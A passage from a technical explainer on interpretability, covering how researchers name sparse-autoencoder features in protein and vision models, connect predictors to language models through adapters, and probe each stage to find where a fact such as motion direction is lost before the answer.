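| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Training leads the autoencoder to use the third feature alone, at slightly less than its accurate value. If many inputs produce latent states along (0.6, 0.8), having a feature for that direction lowers the training loss. The latent state then encodes three patterns in two numbers, and neither number represents the third pattern by itself. Researchers therefore look for words that describe directions rather than individual numbers.

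The features also depend on settings the researchers choose, such as the size of the autoencoder. Biohub, a research organization, has released autoencoders of many sizes for its protein model ESMC. Its *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a small one may have a single feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Both sets of features come from the same latent states, so neither is the definitive list of the predictor's concepts. The features also omit any information the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so naming them leaves that information undescribed.

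### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

To name a feature, researchers usually run many inputs through the predictor, pick the ones that activate the feature most, and ask a person or a language model what those inputs have in common. Ferrando and colleagues did this for the image encoders inside two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on ImageNet photos, then showed the vision-language model the five photos with the highest average activation for each feature. In one version they masked the parts of each photo where the feature was inactive, and in another they showed the whole photo with a green heatmap over the active parts.

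With this method, a description can include things that merely appear alongside what the feature responds to. The model described one feature as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms," although the feature seems to have responded to the branches. Someone captioning such photos would also mention the bird.

Ferrando and colleagues looked at 300 features for which this method and a second one, described below, differed most in how well their names fitted the active region. With heatmaps on InternVL3, naming from the strongest examples gave animal names to 125 features that the second method described as background. With masks, it did so for only 19, so the visible surroundings probably caused most of these errors. The 300 features are not a representative sample, so the figures don't show how common the error is overall.

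### Naming a feature by steering

The second method, which Ferrando and colleagues published in March 2026, needs no photos. They gave the vision-language model a plain white image and, in one layer of its image encoder, changed the latent state at every position:

h ← h + αdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. This is called steering. They then asked the model to describe the highlighted element in the image in one sentence. For the feature with the bird, the model described thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries. They also combined the methods by steering the feature while giving the model the five strongest photos.

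To score a name, they had a segmentation model mark where the name applied in new photos, and divided the area that this region shared with the feature's active region by the total area the two covered. They also had an image generator draw pictures from the name, and measured how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photo did. Guessing would score 0.5 on this second test. A third score is CLIP's similarity between the name and the active region. These are the averages for 1,000 features of Gemma 3's encoder, with masked photos:

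| Source of the name | Overlap | Generated pictures | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest photos | 0.206 | 0.740 | 0.190 |
| Steering | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.186 |
| Both together | 0.209 | 0.806 | 0.193 |
| Steering along a random direction | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.179 |

Steering produced much better names than random directions did, so the names depend on the feature. Steering still did worse than the strongest photos on generated pictures, and combining the two worked best. CLIP similarity barely separates names for real features from names for random directions, so it is not a very useful test.

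The test with generated pictures also has a weakness, because it can give a wrong name a high score. If a branch feature were named "bird", a generated picture of a bird on a branch would still activate it. On the full set of Gemma 3's features, names from heatmaps scored 0.791 and names from masks 0.723, although heatmaps were more likely to produce an animal's name for a background feature.

The name may also come from the language model rather than the feature. Steering worked better with larger language models, but the largest one, with 27 billion parameters, described a stylized bird in flight when Ferrando and colleagues gave it the white image without steering. The two smaller models correctly described a blank image. The results for random directions show that such inventions don't score well on average, but someone reading a single name can't tell whether it came from the feature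 or the language model.

Both encoders were also already connected to a language model, and Gemma 3's encoder had been trained on images paired with text. V-JEPA 2 has no such connection, so researchers would have to train an adapter before they could use steering on it. The names could then describe only what the adapter passes to the language model.

### A predictor of protein sequences

Proteins allow a stricter check than photos because biologists have annotated many of them position by position. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The predictor ESM-2 learns from these strings by guessing hidden letters, about 15% of the total, from the rest. Researchers call it a protein language model, but its training data contain no sentences about proteins.

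In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, turning the 320 numbers for each amino acid into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein records. The concepts include binding sites and domains (sections of a protein with a recognizable structure or function). In the best layer, 2,548 features matched at least one concept. The features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the 320 original numbers in any layer matched a concept, and they covered only 15 concepts.

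Simon and Zou repeated the procedure after shuffling ESM-2's weights. No feature then matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the original matches reflect something ESM-2 learned. But hundreds of features still responded to particular amino acids, so a feature with a clear name may reflect only what was in the input.

The number of matches also depends on the predictor. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared two versions of ESM-2 using autoencoders of equal size and the same 476 concepts. Features from the version with 3 billion parameters matched 233 concepts, while those from the smaller version matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The concepts came from the same describers, so a difference this large is good evidence that the predictors themselves differ.

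### A name that is plausible but too broad

One of Simon and Zou's features, number 7653, was active only in tyrosine recombinase domains, so "tyrosine recombinase domain" seems a good name for it. But it was active at just two positions in each domain. Their test set had 45 of these proteins, and the reported scores imply roughly these counts:

| Amino acids | What the name predicts | What the feature does | Number |
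|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed positions in each domain | Active | Active | 90 |
| The rest of each domain | Active | Inactive | About 8,100 |
| Outside the domains | Inactive | Inactive | All the others |

Precision is the share of active positions that lie inside a domain, which is 1. Recall is the share of the domains' positions where the feature is active, which is 0.011. The usual way to combine them is

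F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives about 0.02. Simon and Zou count recall differently, treating a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. Recall is then 1, and so is F1. They counted a feature as matching a concept if this adjusted F1 was above 0.5.

Their reason is that a feature shouldn't lose points for being more specific than the database. This scoring makes sense for identifying which domain a feature belongs to, but it gives a perfect score to a name that is wrong at 99% of the domain's positions.

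A name can also be too narrow. Three features matched a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first was specific to that family, but the other two also responded to similar barrels in other proteins.

Several features can share a name while responding to different things. Setlur and colleagues found four features whose best database label was "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain," each active in a different part of the domain. Someone reading only the labels would think the predictor had encoded the same fact four times.

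### Testing a name against the predictor

A feature's name implies which inputs should activate it, so researchers can test the name on inputs that weren't used to choose it. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, examples of proteins that activated a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, and asked it to describe the feature. They then gave Claude the description and database records for new proteins, and asked it to predict how strongly each protein would activate the feature. Across 1,200 randomly selected features, the median correlation between predicted and measured activations was 0.72.

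This is a good result, but the database records gave Claude information beyond the name. Claude also predicted only each protein's highest activation, not where it occurred. The name "tyrosine recombinase domain" could therefore pass this test easily.

Even so, the test has an advantage over training on captions, because it compares the name with an activation computed from the latent state rather than with a person's answer. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has a feature that is active when the stone on the pedestal glints like glass. Its strongest examples would all show a sparkling stone, so a describer might name it "diamond on a pedestal," almost the opposite of what it tracks. If that name were right, the feature would also be active for the real diamond, but it isn't. The test wouldn't supply the right name, but it would reject this one if the new clips included the real diamond,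 even if no person could tell the two stones apart.

A name can predict a feature's activations well even if the predictor doesn't use the feature. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature and see how the output changes. Simon and Zou tested three features that were active at every third amino acid in stretches where glycine repeats at that interval. When they increased one of these features at a single glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places along. Increasing features that responded to glycine in general affected only the position where the change was made. This difference supports the distinction between "repeating glycine" and "glycine" much better than the activations alone.

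Removing a feature is a similar test. ESM-2 can also predict which amino acids will lie close together once the protein folds. Setlur and colleagues gradually removed a feature they had linked to how far apart such amino acids are along the chain, and the predicted contacts changed steadily. However, their paper calls the change a decrease in one place and an increase in another. The experiment therefore suggests that ESM-2 uses the feature, but it does little to confirm the name.

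Laboratory measurements provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's description. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that change one amino acid. Proteins lost more of their function in experiments when the mutation silenced a named feature at more positions.

### How people's descriptions return

The names given to ESMC's features can depend heavily on the choice of examples. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features in one of Biohub's autoencoders. According to slides by Yoo on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, the paper that introduced the system, GPT-5 agents proposed each description from the Swiss-Prot proteins that activated the feature most and checked it on other proteins. Swiss-Prot contains proteins that biologists have already catalogued, so if a feature responds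 mainly to proteins from unstudied microbes, its description will reflect the nearest catalogued examples.

People's vocabulary also limits the names. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* says that the naming system maps features onto known biology from databases. A system that has to describe every feature in those terms will do so whether or not the description fits. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven categories of description, such as structural motifs and binding sites, which together cover 16,113 of the 16,384 features. By contrast, Swiss-Prot labels fit fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found across ESM-2's layers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ESMC is a far larger model and a written description is easier to satisfy than an F1 threshold.

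That vocabulary is small in some areas. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that in 2025 one major database had only about 350 motifs, which are short sequence patterns with known functions.

Hu and colleagues used ESMC's features to predict an enzyme's class. For enzymes that break bonds using water, the most informative feature had a description of the catalytic site typical of that class. The test was not independent of the naming, because both used Swiss-Prot, so it is weaker confirmation of the description than it seems.

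People's preferences can also decide which names are kept. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) extracted features from CLIP's image encoder and had language models name each one from the photos that activated it most strongly. They then used other prompts to score the names, favoring concepts that were visible, helped to tell the classes apart and did not describe the background, and dropped the names that scored low. This makes a tidier list of concepts for a classifier, but if the classifier recognized boats by the water around them, the filter would remove the feature an investigator needed to know about.

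*ProtSAE* (2025) uses human annotations even earlier, while the autoencoder is still learning its features. This may make the features easier to name, but it loses the main advantage of finding them without text.

### Features without a human word

Sometimes a feature lacks a matching label only because the database is incomplete. One of Simon and Zou's features responded to a known pattern called a Nudix box. It was strongly active in one protein with no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but a second database recorded the pattern there. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* found at least 491 missing structural labels in a similar way. An interface that imitated the original database would have repeated these omissions.

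Other features may not correspond to any concept that biologists have named. Setlur and colleagues tried to describe features by the shape of the protein instead. They took a window of 21 positions around each amino acid and calculated 44 numbers, mostly about how the chain curves, twists and touches itself. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where each feature would be active. The link between the numbers and the feature's activity was statistically significant for 84% to 94% of the features, depending on the layer.

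Most of these links were weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01, between 82% and 95% of the linked features scored below 0.3. A significant link shows that a feature is related to shape, but is far from enough to describe the feature. The shapes came mostly from AlphaFold, another predictor, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the reasoning circular.

For a small number of features, the description worked well even on unlabeled proteins. In one layer, the classifiers for 376 features scored above 0.5 on typical proteins from a collection of uncharacterized microbial families. Researchers can check a statement such as "this feature is active where the chain bends like this" on these proteins without a biological name. But people chose the 44 measurements, so a pattern that depends on something else would remain undescribed.

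An unnamed feature already provides some information about the predictor. The autoencoder calculates the feature's activation from the latent state alone, so the number can't be an imitation of what a person would say. But a reader can learn from it only that the latent state contains a pattern that also occurs with certain other inputs. Researchers can add descriptions of when the pattern occurs, what changes in the output if they remove it, or what it correlates with in the world. These descriptions could be accurate before anyone has a word for the pattern, and a new word could later serve as shorthand for them. This is a practical version of the new notation that Chalmers thinks interpreters may need.

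In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues treat useful features with no known function as hypotheses about biology that is not yet understood. For example, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features associated with high melting temperatures in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some were active at known stabilizing parts, such as chemical bonds that hold the chain together, and others at amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. An engineer could mutate those amino acids and measure the melting temperature to test whether the features track something real, even if they never get a name.

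## Connecting the predictor to a language model through an adapter

Even if researchers name a predictor's features well, a user still has to work out which of several thousand matter for a particular question. An adapter avoids this by turning the features into inputs for a language model, so a user can ask "Is the man opening the door or closing it?" about a clip and get a sentence in reply.

This is the most convenient interface so far, but its answers draw on both the predictor and the language model. The language model has learned from a great deal of text about doors, so it can often produce a plausible answer with little or no information from the predictor.

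### From features to words

For one clip and one question, the system works like this:

1. The predictor's encoder turns the clip into feature vectors h₁, …, hₙ, one for each small block of video.
2. The adapter, also called a projector, converts each vector to the length that the language model takes as input. It often has two layers: zᵢ = W₂σ(W₁hᵢ + b₁) + b₂. The Ws are matrices of weights, the bs are offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.
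3. The language model turns the words of the question into vectors, as it does with any text. The software joins these to the adapter's vectors in a single sequence.
4. The language model computes a probability for every possible next word. The software picks a word, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

The adapter's vectors lie in the same space as the vectors for words, but they don't have to match any particular word.

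Training uses pictures and clips that already have a caption, or a question and its answer. If w₁, …, w_T are the words of the caption or answer and q is the question, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, q, z₁, …, zₙ)

A word that the system gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while a word with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01. Training adjusts the adapter, and often other parts, to make the describer's words more probable.

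Researchers tried two simple versions of this. In 2021, one team kept a language model frozen and trained an image encoder to produce inputs for it. In 2022, another team froze both an image encoder and a language model and trained only a linear map between them. The language model could then caption pictures, even when the image encoder had been trained without text. However, encoders trained on labels or captions were better at conveying what kind of object a picture showed.

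### What to train and how much to pass on

Later systems usually train more than the adapter. In *PerceptionLM*, Cho, Madotto and colleagues (2025) first trained only a two-layer projector on a million captioned images, with the encoder and language model frozen. This kept the projector's random starting weights from destabilizing the later stages, when they trained all three parts together.

The choice of which parts to train affects what researchers can conclude from the answers. If the encoder is frozen, the answers at least depend on the predictor that researchers wanted to question. Training the language model may help it use the new vectors, but it can also learn how the people or models that wrote the training text tend to answer.

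A second choice is how many vectors to pass to the language model, because longer sequences take more compute to process. The largest V-JEPA 2 system passes 288 vectors per frame, or 9,216 for a 32-frame clip. In V-JEPA-LM, Kim and colleagues reduce 9,216 vectors to 1,024.

How an adapter reduces the encoder's features can matter more than how many it keeps. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to say whether a clip was playing forward or backward. The frozen encoder produced a 16 × 16 × 16 grid of features across time, height and width, and they compared three adapters for shrinking it. One was a Q-Former, which has a fixed number of trained query vectors that each collect a weighted mixture of features from the whole clip. The other two average neighboring features, one mostly across time and the other only across space, and then apply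 two layers.

| Adapter | Accuracy with 256 vectors | Accuracy with 1,024 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | Close to chance (50%) | Close to chance (50%) |
| Fewer steps in time, more spatial detail | 78.8% | 91.8% |
| All 16 steps in time, less spatial detail | 92.0% | 95.1% |

People get 89.2% on this test. Every row used the same encoder, so someone who had tried only the Q-Former might have wrongly concluded that the predictor didn't encode the direction of time. The labels came from reversing half of the clips, so they didn't contain a describer's mistakes or omissions. The training also directly rewarded the system for using the direction of time, which training on ordinary captions rarely does.

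### Who writes the text

When a system learns from tens of millions of examples, models now write most of the descriptions. About 66 million of the 75 million examples that Cho and colleagues assembled have model-written text. For a video, one model captions single frames and another captions the clip. A language model then merges these captions with any existing labels into one description and writes questions and answers based on it.

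Questions written from captions can cover only what the captions mention. If the captions leave out which way a car is going, the questions will too, no matter how many there are.

Cho and colleagues found that this kind of text stopped helping much on harder tests. They fitted the error to a power of the computation used in training. On general questions about videos, the exponent was −0.15, so ten times the computation would cut the error by about 29%. On tests of fine-grained activity, timing and long videos, it was −0.03, so the cut would be only about 7%. They suspect that the text lacked the knowledge these tests require, though harder questions may simply be harder to learn. So they collected 2.4 million questions about details such as direction of movement and number of repetitions. Models wrote the questions, and people checked the answers and replaced the wrong ones.

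### V-JEPA 2 with a language model

V-JEPA 2 is a good test of the method because its encoder learned by predicting the features of hidden blocks of video, without text. Assran and colleagues believe they were the first to use such an encoder in a system that answers questions about video.

To compare four frozen encoders, they first joined each one to the same language model, Qwen2-7B, and trained each combination on the same 18 million examples. The table gives the average over seven tests and the results of two of them. PerceptionTest covers memory, physics and the meaning of events. MVP uses pairs of nearly identical videos and gives credit only if the system answers correctly for both videos.

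| Frozen encoder | What it learned from | Average | PerceptionTest | MVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images without text | 45.7 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 48.1 | 72.4 | 26.2 |
| Perception Encoder | Images with text | 49.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video and images without text | 52.3 | 72.0 | 31.1 |

An encoder can evidently work well with a language model without having learned from text. But V-JEPA 2 was also the only one of the four encoders that processed frames together, and DINOv2, which also learned without text, came last. V-JEPA 2's advantage therefore probably comes from video. In a further test, its scores rose as the systems received more frames, while DINOv2's stayed flat or fell.

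When Assran and colleagues let training change V-JEPA 2's weights as well, the average score rose from 52.3 to 54.4 and the PerceptionTest score from 72.0 to 77.7. They note that freezing the weights gives a cleaner signal about the quality of the features. The lower scores, from the frozen model, are the relevant ones for someone who wants to know what the original predictor encodes.

Their largest system used 88.5 million training pairs, a collection similar to PerceptionLM's, and Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It beat the PerceptionLM system of the same size on five of seven tests:

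| Test | V-JEPA 2 with Llama 3.1 | PerceptionLM |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptionTest | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| MVP | 44.5 | 39.7 |
| TempCompass | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| TemporalBench | 36.7 | 28.3 |
| TOMATO | 40.3 | 33.2 |
| TVBench | 60.6 | 63.5 |
| MVBench | 73.5 | 77.1 |

In 2025, these were the best published results for models of this size on the first five tests. V-JEPA-LM has since outscored the system on four of the six tests that both report. The large system followed PerceptionLM's recipe, in which the later stages train every part, so the encoder that produced these scores had probably been trained on more than video alone. The PerceptionTest score also came after extra training on examples from that test.

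### What a good score shows

A high score shows that the language model gets enough information about the videos to answer many questions correctly, but not how much of each answer came from the features. MVBench, for instance, is weighted toward questions that can be answered from a single frame, and a language model needs only a rough idea of the scene to guess well on those. MVP is better evidence, because a system that gives the same answer to both videos in a pair gets no credit.

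The scores are also a poor guide to which predictor encodes more. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) noticed in *V-JEPA 2.1* that V-JEPA 2's training loss covers only the hidden blocks. Training therefore did not push the encoder to record local detail in the vectors for the visible blocks, and linear probes recovered little about a scene's layout. When they applied the loss to visible blocks too, a depth-estimating probe's error fell from 0.682 to 0.473, and a probe that labeled the parts of a picture improved from 22.2 to 33.9 out of 100.

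Yet the language model built on the finished V-JEPA 2.1 encoder scored slightly lower than the one built on V-JEPA 2 on three tests of motion and timing, with 74.0 on TempCompass, 38.0 on TOMATO and 43.2 on MVP. It scored higher on MVBench and TVBench. It trained on fewer pairs, 72.5 million, which may explain part of the lower scores. Making a predictor's features easier to probe did not reliably improve the language model's answers.

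### What the training loss rewards

Across training examples with the same question and the same features, the average loss is lowest when the system gives each possible answer a probability equal to its share of the describers' answers. If 90% of the answers are "diamond" and 10% are "glass," the best output gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whatever the stone really was. Like the ideal aligner, the ideal system is therefore a human simulator that works from the predictor's features.

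The loss also determines how much effort a fact is worth. The most that the features can save, on average, is

I(Y; H | Q)

which is the information that the features H provide about the describer's text Y once the question Q is known. Suppose that every caption names one of 1,000 equally common objects. Encoding the object saves log 1,000, or 6.9, per caption. If only one caption in 50 says whether something moves left or right, conveying the direction saves log 2, or 0.69, in that one caption, and an average of 0.014. Training then rewards conveying the object about 500 times as much as conveying the direction, even if the predictor encodes both perfectly.

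This may be why Kim and colleagues could use a linear probe to read playback speed from the features while the language model's answers stayed at chance level.

### Prior and evidence

Bayes' rule separates the two sources of an answer. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, the log-odds are

log [P(A | q, h) / P(B | q, h)] = log [P(A | q) / P(B | q)] + log [P(h | A, q) / P(h | B, q)]

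The first term on the right is the language prior, which is what the system would predict from the question alone. The second is the evidence from the features, which is positive if these features occur more often with answer A than with answer B.

Suppose that a clip shows a man closing a door, and that in the training text 95% of the answers to such questions are "opening." The prior is log(95/5) = 2.94 in favor of "opening." What the system then answers depends on how strongly the evidence favors "closing":

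| Evidence for "closing" | Evidence term | Total log-odds for "opening" | Probability of "opening" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | −1.39 | 1.56 | 83% |
| 19 to 1 | −2.94 | 0 | 50% |
| 99 to 1 | −4.60 | −1.65 | 16% |

When the features favor the correct answer, "closing," by 4 to 1, the prior still makes "opening" the most probable answer. Without the prior, "closing" would have a probability of 80%.

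Relying on a strong prior can be reasonable. If 95% of the doors in such clips really are opening, "opening" is the better answer even when the evidence favors "closing" by 4 to 1. But the user then learns little about the predictor from the answer, and the prior may reflect what people write about more than what happens. The adapter and language model may also use the predictor's features badly. The predictor's state might support "closing" by 99 to 1, while they have learned to extract evidence of only 4 to 1. The system would then answer "opening" where a direct translator would answer "closing," and the user couldn't tell from the answer alone that the predictor was right.

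The rest of the scene can have the same effect as a prior. Kim and colleagues treat the log-odds as roughly a weighted sum of the features. They compare a clip with an altered copy, such as the clip in reverse, and define c as the average of the two clips' features and d as half their difference. If g is the vector of weights, the log-odds are g·c + g·d for the clip and g·c − g·d for the copy. With g·c = 2 and g·d = 0.5, these are 2.5 and 1.5, so the system answers "opening" both times. The hand and the handle appear in both clips, and their contribution outweighs that of the difference in motion.

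Stronger evidence would not solve the SmartVault problem, because the evidence term measures how well the features predict the *describer's* answer, and the altered glint doesn't change that answer.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, measured how six vision-language models weigh a picture against text that contradicts it. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source. But they adjusted the weights only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text.

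Tests on robots show that a trained system can ignore a source of information altogether. One type of control system followed the instruction in 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% of trials where the layout of the scene also identified it. In another test, a visual tag identified the task in every training frame, but the system never learned to use it because the instructions were already enough to fit the data. A second type of system still followed a changed instruction in 28% of trials, so the effect depends on how the system was trained. Similarly, a language model may not learn to use a feature of the predictor when the wording of the questions already gives away the answers.

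### Predicting a vector instead of words

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) changes the training target from the answer's text to a vector that represents it. The system also takes frozen V-JEPA 2 features and a question and passes them through eight layers from a Llama model, but it outputs a single vector of 1,536 numbers. A text encoder turns the correct answer into a vector of the same length, and training matches the two with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. For multiple-choice questions, the software picks the candidate whose vector is closest to the output. A separate decoder can turn the output into words when a user wants them.

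Training on a text encoder's embeddings instead of words is meant to avoid penalizing harmless differences in wording. For example, a person asked what will happen if someone flips a light switch down might say "the lamp is turned off" or "room will go dark." Both answers are right, but they have no words in common, so training on words treats them as unrelated sequences. A good text encoder gives them similar embeddings.

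This made learning more efficient in a comparison that used the same frozen encoder and training data for both methods. After 15 million examples, Chen and colleagues' method had the right category among its top five guesses 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for word prediction, and its caption score was about twice as high (14.8 against 7.1). But the shared encoder, the Perception Encoder, had been trained with text, so the result doesn't show how much the method helps with features from a predictor like V-JEPA 2.

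The change solves only part of the problem of finding out what a predictor encodes. The target depends less on phrasing, but it still comes from a describer's text and so has the same omissions and mistakes. The text encoder also determines which differences between descriptions matter. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on sets of three descriptions, two with the same meaning and one with a different meaning, to see whether the matching two had the closest vectors. For descriptions of spatial relations, they did only 35.9% of the time, where chance is about 33%, and the text encoders of CLIP and two similar models did no better. If "the cat is left of the dog" and "the cat is right of the dog" have nearly the same vector, training does little to make the system convey which side the cat is on.

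### Explanations for a self-driving car

People sometimes want to know why a system acted as it did, as well as what it detected. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues attached a text generator to a network that controls a car. The controller takes dashcam video and measurements such as speed, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. The generator produces sentences such as "The car slows down because the light is red."

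Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state and describe what caused its behavior, from rationalizations, which justify the behavior afterward. They argue that rationalizations may help passengers accept a self-driving car but are less useful for understanding what causes its behavior.

Kim and colleagues' training text consisted entirely of rationalizations. Online workers watched 6,984 videos of people driving, imagined being a driving instructor, and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. The workers couldn't know what the driver was thinking, and the controller wasn't driving the car in any of the videos. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that nobody can obtain true explanations of the controller's decisions to train on.

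They tried instead to tie the text to the controller through attention. The controller divides each frame into 240 regions, gives region i a weight αᵢ, and bases its decision on the weighted sum of the regions' features, Σαᵢxᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and a region with almost no weight can hardly affect the decision. In the *strongly aligned* version, the text generator receives these weighted sums, so it has to rely on the same regions. In the *weakly aligned* version, it has its own weights βᵢ, and training adds a penalty for departing from the controller's:

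λ Σᵢ αᵢ(log αᵢ − log βᵢ)

For example, if the controller puts 0.9 of its weight on the car ahead and 0.1 elsewhere, while the generator divides its weight equally between the two, the penalty is 0.37λ. If the weights match, the penalty is zero. A third version, the rationalizer, has no penalty. All three versions also receive the controller's chosen acceleration and change of course.

The researchers used CIDEr, a measure of overlap in wording, to compare the explanations with those from the workers, and asked judges whether the explanations for 250 clips were correct.

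| Version | CIDEr | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalizer | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The advantage of alignment is smaller than it appears from the CIDEr scores in the table. The two aligned versions there used a controller trained to concentrate on fewer regions, which made its driving somewhat less accurate, while the rationalizer used a controller trained without this pressure. With the rationalizer's controller, the aligned versions scored only 62.2 and 64.2. The judges' preference for weak alignment over rationalization was a difference of 5 clips out of 250.

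Alignment restricts where in the picture the generator gets its evidence. In one example, the controller put weight on a slow car ahead, and the aligned versions mentioned the car. The rationalizer missed it and wrote that the driver was turning right. But a region can contain both a traffic light and a car's brake lights, and the weights don't show which influenced the controller. Kim and colleagues add that even a region with a high weight may have had no effect on the decision, and suggest filtering out such regions in future work.

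Neither test measures whether an explanation is introspective, because both give high scores to explanations that seem right to people watching the video. Suppose the controller brakes because of a shadow on the road, at a junction where the light is also red. "Because the light is red" would match the workers' text and satisfy the judges. "Because there is a shadow on the road" would probably count as an error, even though it is the real reason the controller braked.

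## Finding where the predictor's knowledge is lost on the way to the answer

To test whether an interface's words came from the predictor, researchers can follow one fact through the system and check at each stage whether it is still there. Comparing the words with people's judgments can't show this. In a system with an adapter, the predictor may never encode the fact, the adapter may drop it, or the language model may receive it and still answer something else. The user gets the same wrong answer in each case, but the first may call for a new predictor, the second for a new adapter and the third for different training of the language model.

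### One set of questions at every stage

Stage-by-stage probing works like this:

1. Choose a set of questions about one kind of fact, with answers that are already known.
2. Run every clip and question through the whole system and save the numbers at each stage: the predictor's features, the adapter's output, and the vectors in successive layers of the language model. In the language model, researchers usually take the vector at the answer position, which is the last position before the answer starts.
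3. Train a separate probe at each stage to predict the right answer, and test it on clips that were not in its training.
4. Record the answers that the system itself gives to the same questions.
5. Look for the stage where the score drops.

*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with LLaVA-Video-7B, a language model that takes video as input. Each clip showed a single shape, such as a yellow circle, moving left, right, up or down on a plain background. The model had to choose among the four directions, which appeared in a different order for each clip.

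| Stage | Accuracy (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Probe on the adapter's output | 96.5% |
| Probe on the language model, at the positions of the video | 98.1% |
| Probe on the language model, at the answer position | 95.3% |
| The system's own answer | 27.6% |

The direction is still readable at the position where the system computes its answer, yet the answers are barely more accurate than guessing. Lee and colleagues conclude that the language model fails to connect the direction with the matching option. They found the same failure when the system gave free-form answers, so the multiple-choice format isn't the cause.

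The training text may cause the loss. Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video's instruction data depend on direction. After they trained the adapter and parts of the language model on 100,000 synthetic videos of the same simple kind, with the encoder frozen, the system got 99.7% right. The improvement carried over only partly to harder scenes. When cut-outs of real objects moved over real backgrounds, the answers again fell behind the probe, by 12.1 points. The direction signal was weaker in these scenes, and strengthening it recovered much of the lost accuracy.

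### Which probe scores to trust

The probe's labels should come from the actual scene, for instance from the program that drew the moving circle, because a probe trained on describers' labels also learns their mistakes. In the SmartVault, both the probe and the language model might label a glass copy as a diamond. The scores would then agree at every stage, and nobody would notice that the information about the glint had been lost.

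A probe can also score well by using a shortcut. In the V-JEPA-LM study, Kim and colleagues trained probes to tell which way objects moved in clips and their mirror images. The probes scored above 95% on every encoder, but the object's starting position was enough to predict the direction, presumably because an object moving right tends to start on the left. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by starting their shapes at random positions and testing the probes on new paths.

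A probe can score low even when the features contain the fact, if it receives them in an unsuitable form. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) hid one small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other shapes. They trained probes to identify the target's color and shape from the features of a frozen image encoder, SigLIP. They paired each test picture with an altered copy that had a different correct answer, and counted a success only if the probe got both right. Probes that received a single summary vector for the whole picture succeeded on at most 3.5% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A probe that could learn how to weight the parts of the picture succeeded on 93.5%, and one that received the target's location succeeded on 99.3%.

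The reason is that averaging dilutes small changes. If a change affects 4 of a picture's 500 feature vectors, the average moves by less than 1% as much as those four do. The other shapes also shift the average. The selective probe had less of an advantage on real photos, where it answered both of two color questions about the same photo correctly 17% of the time, compared with about 4% for the summary vectors.

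A language model can also score higher than a probe on the same task. Han and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a clip was playing forward or backward, and it was right 81.1% of the time using features from the video encoder InternVideo2. With their best adapter, the language model reached 95.1% using the same frozen encoder. A larger trained network can extract more information from the features, or compute more from them, than a small one can.

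Even a high score obtained without a shortcut doesn't show that the language model uses the fact. To test that, researchers have to change the latent state and see whether the answer changes.

### Speed questions in V-JEPA-LM

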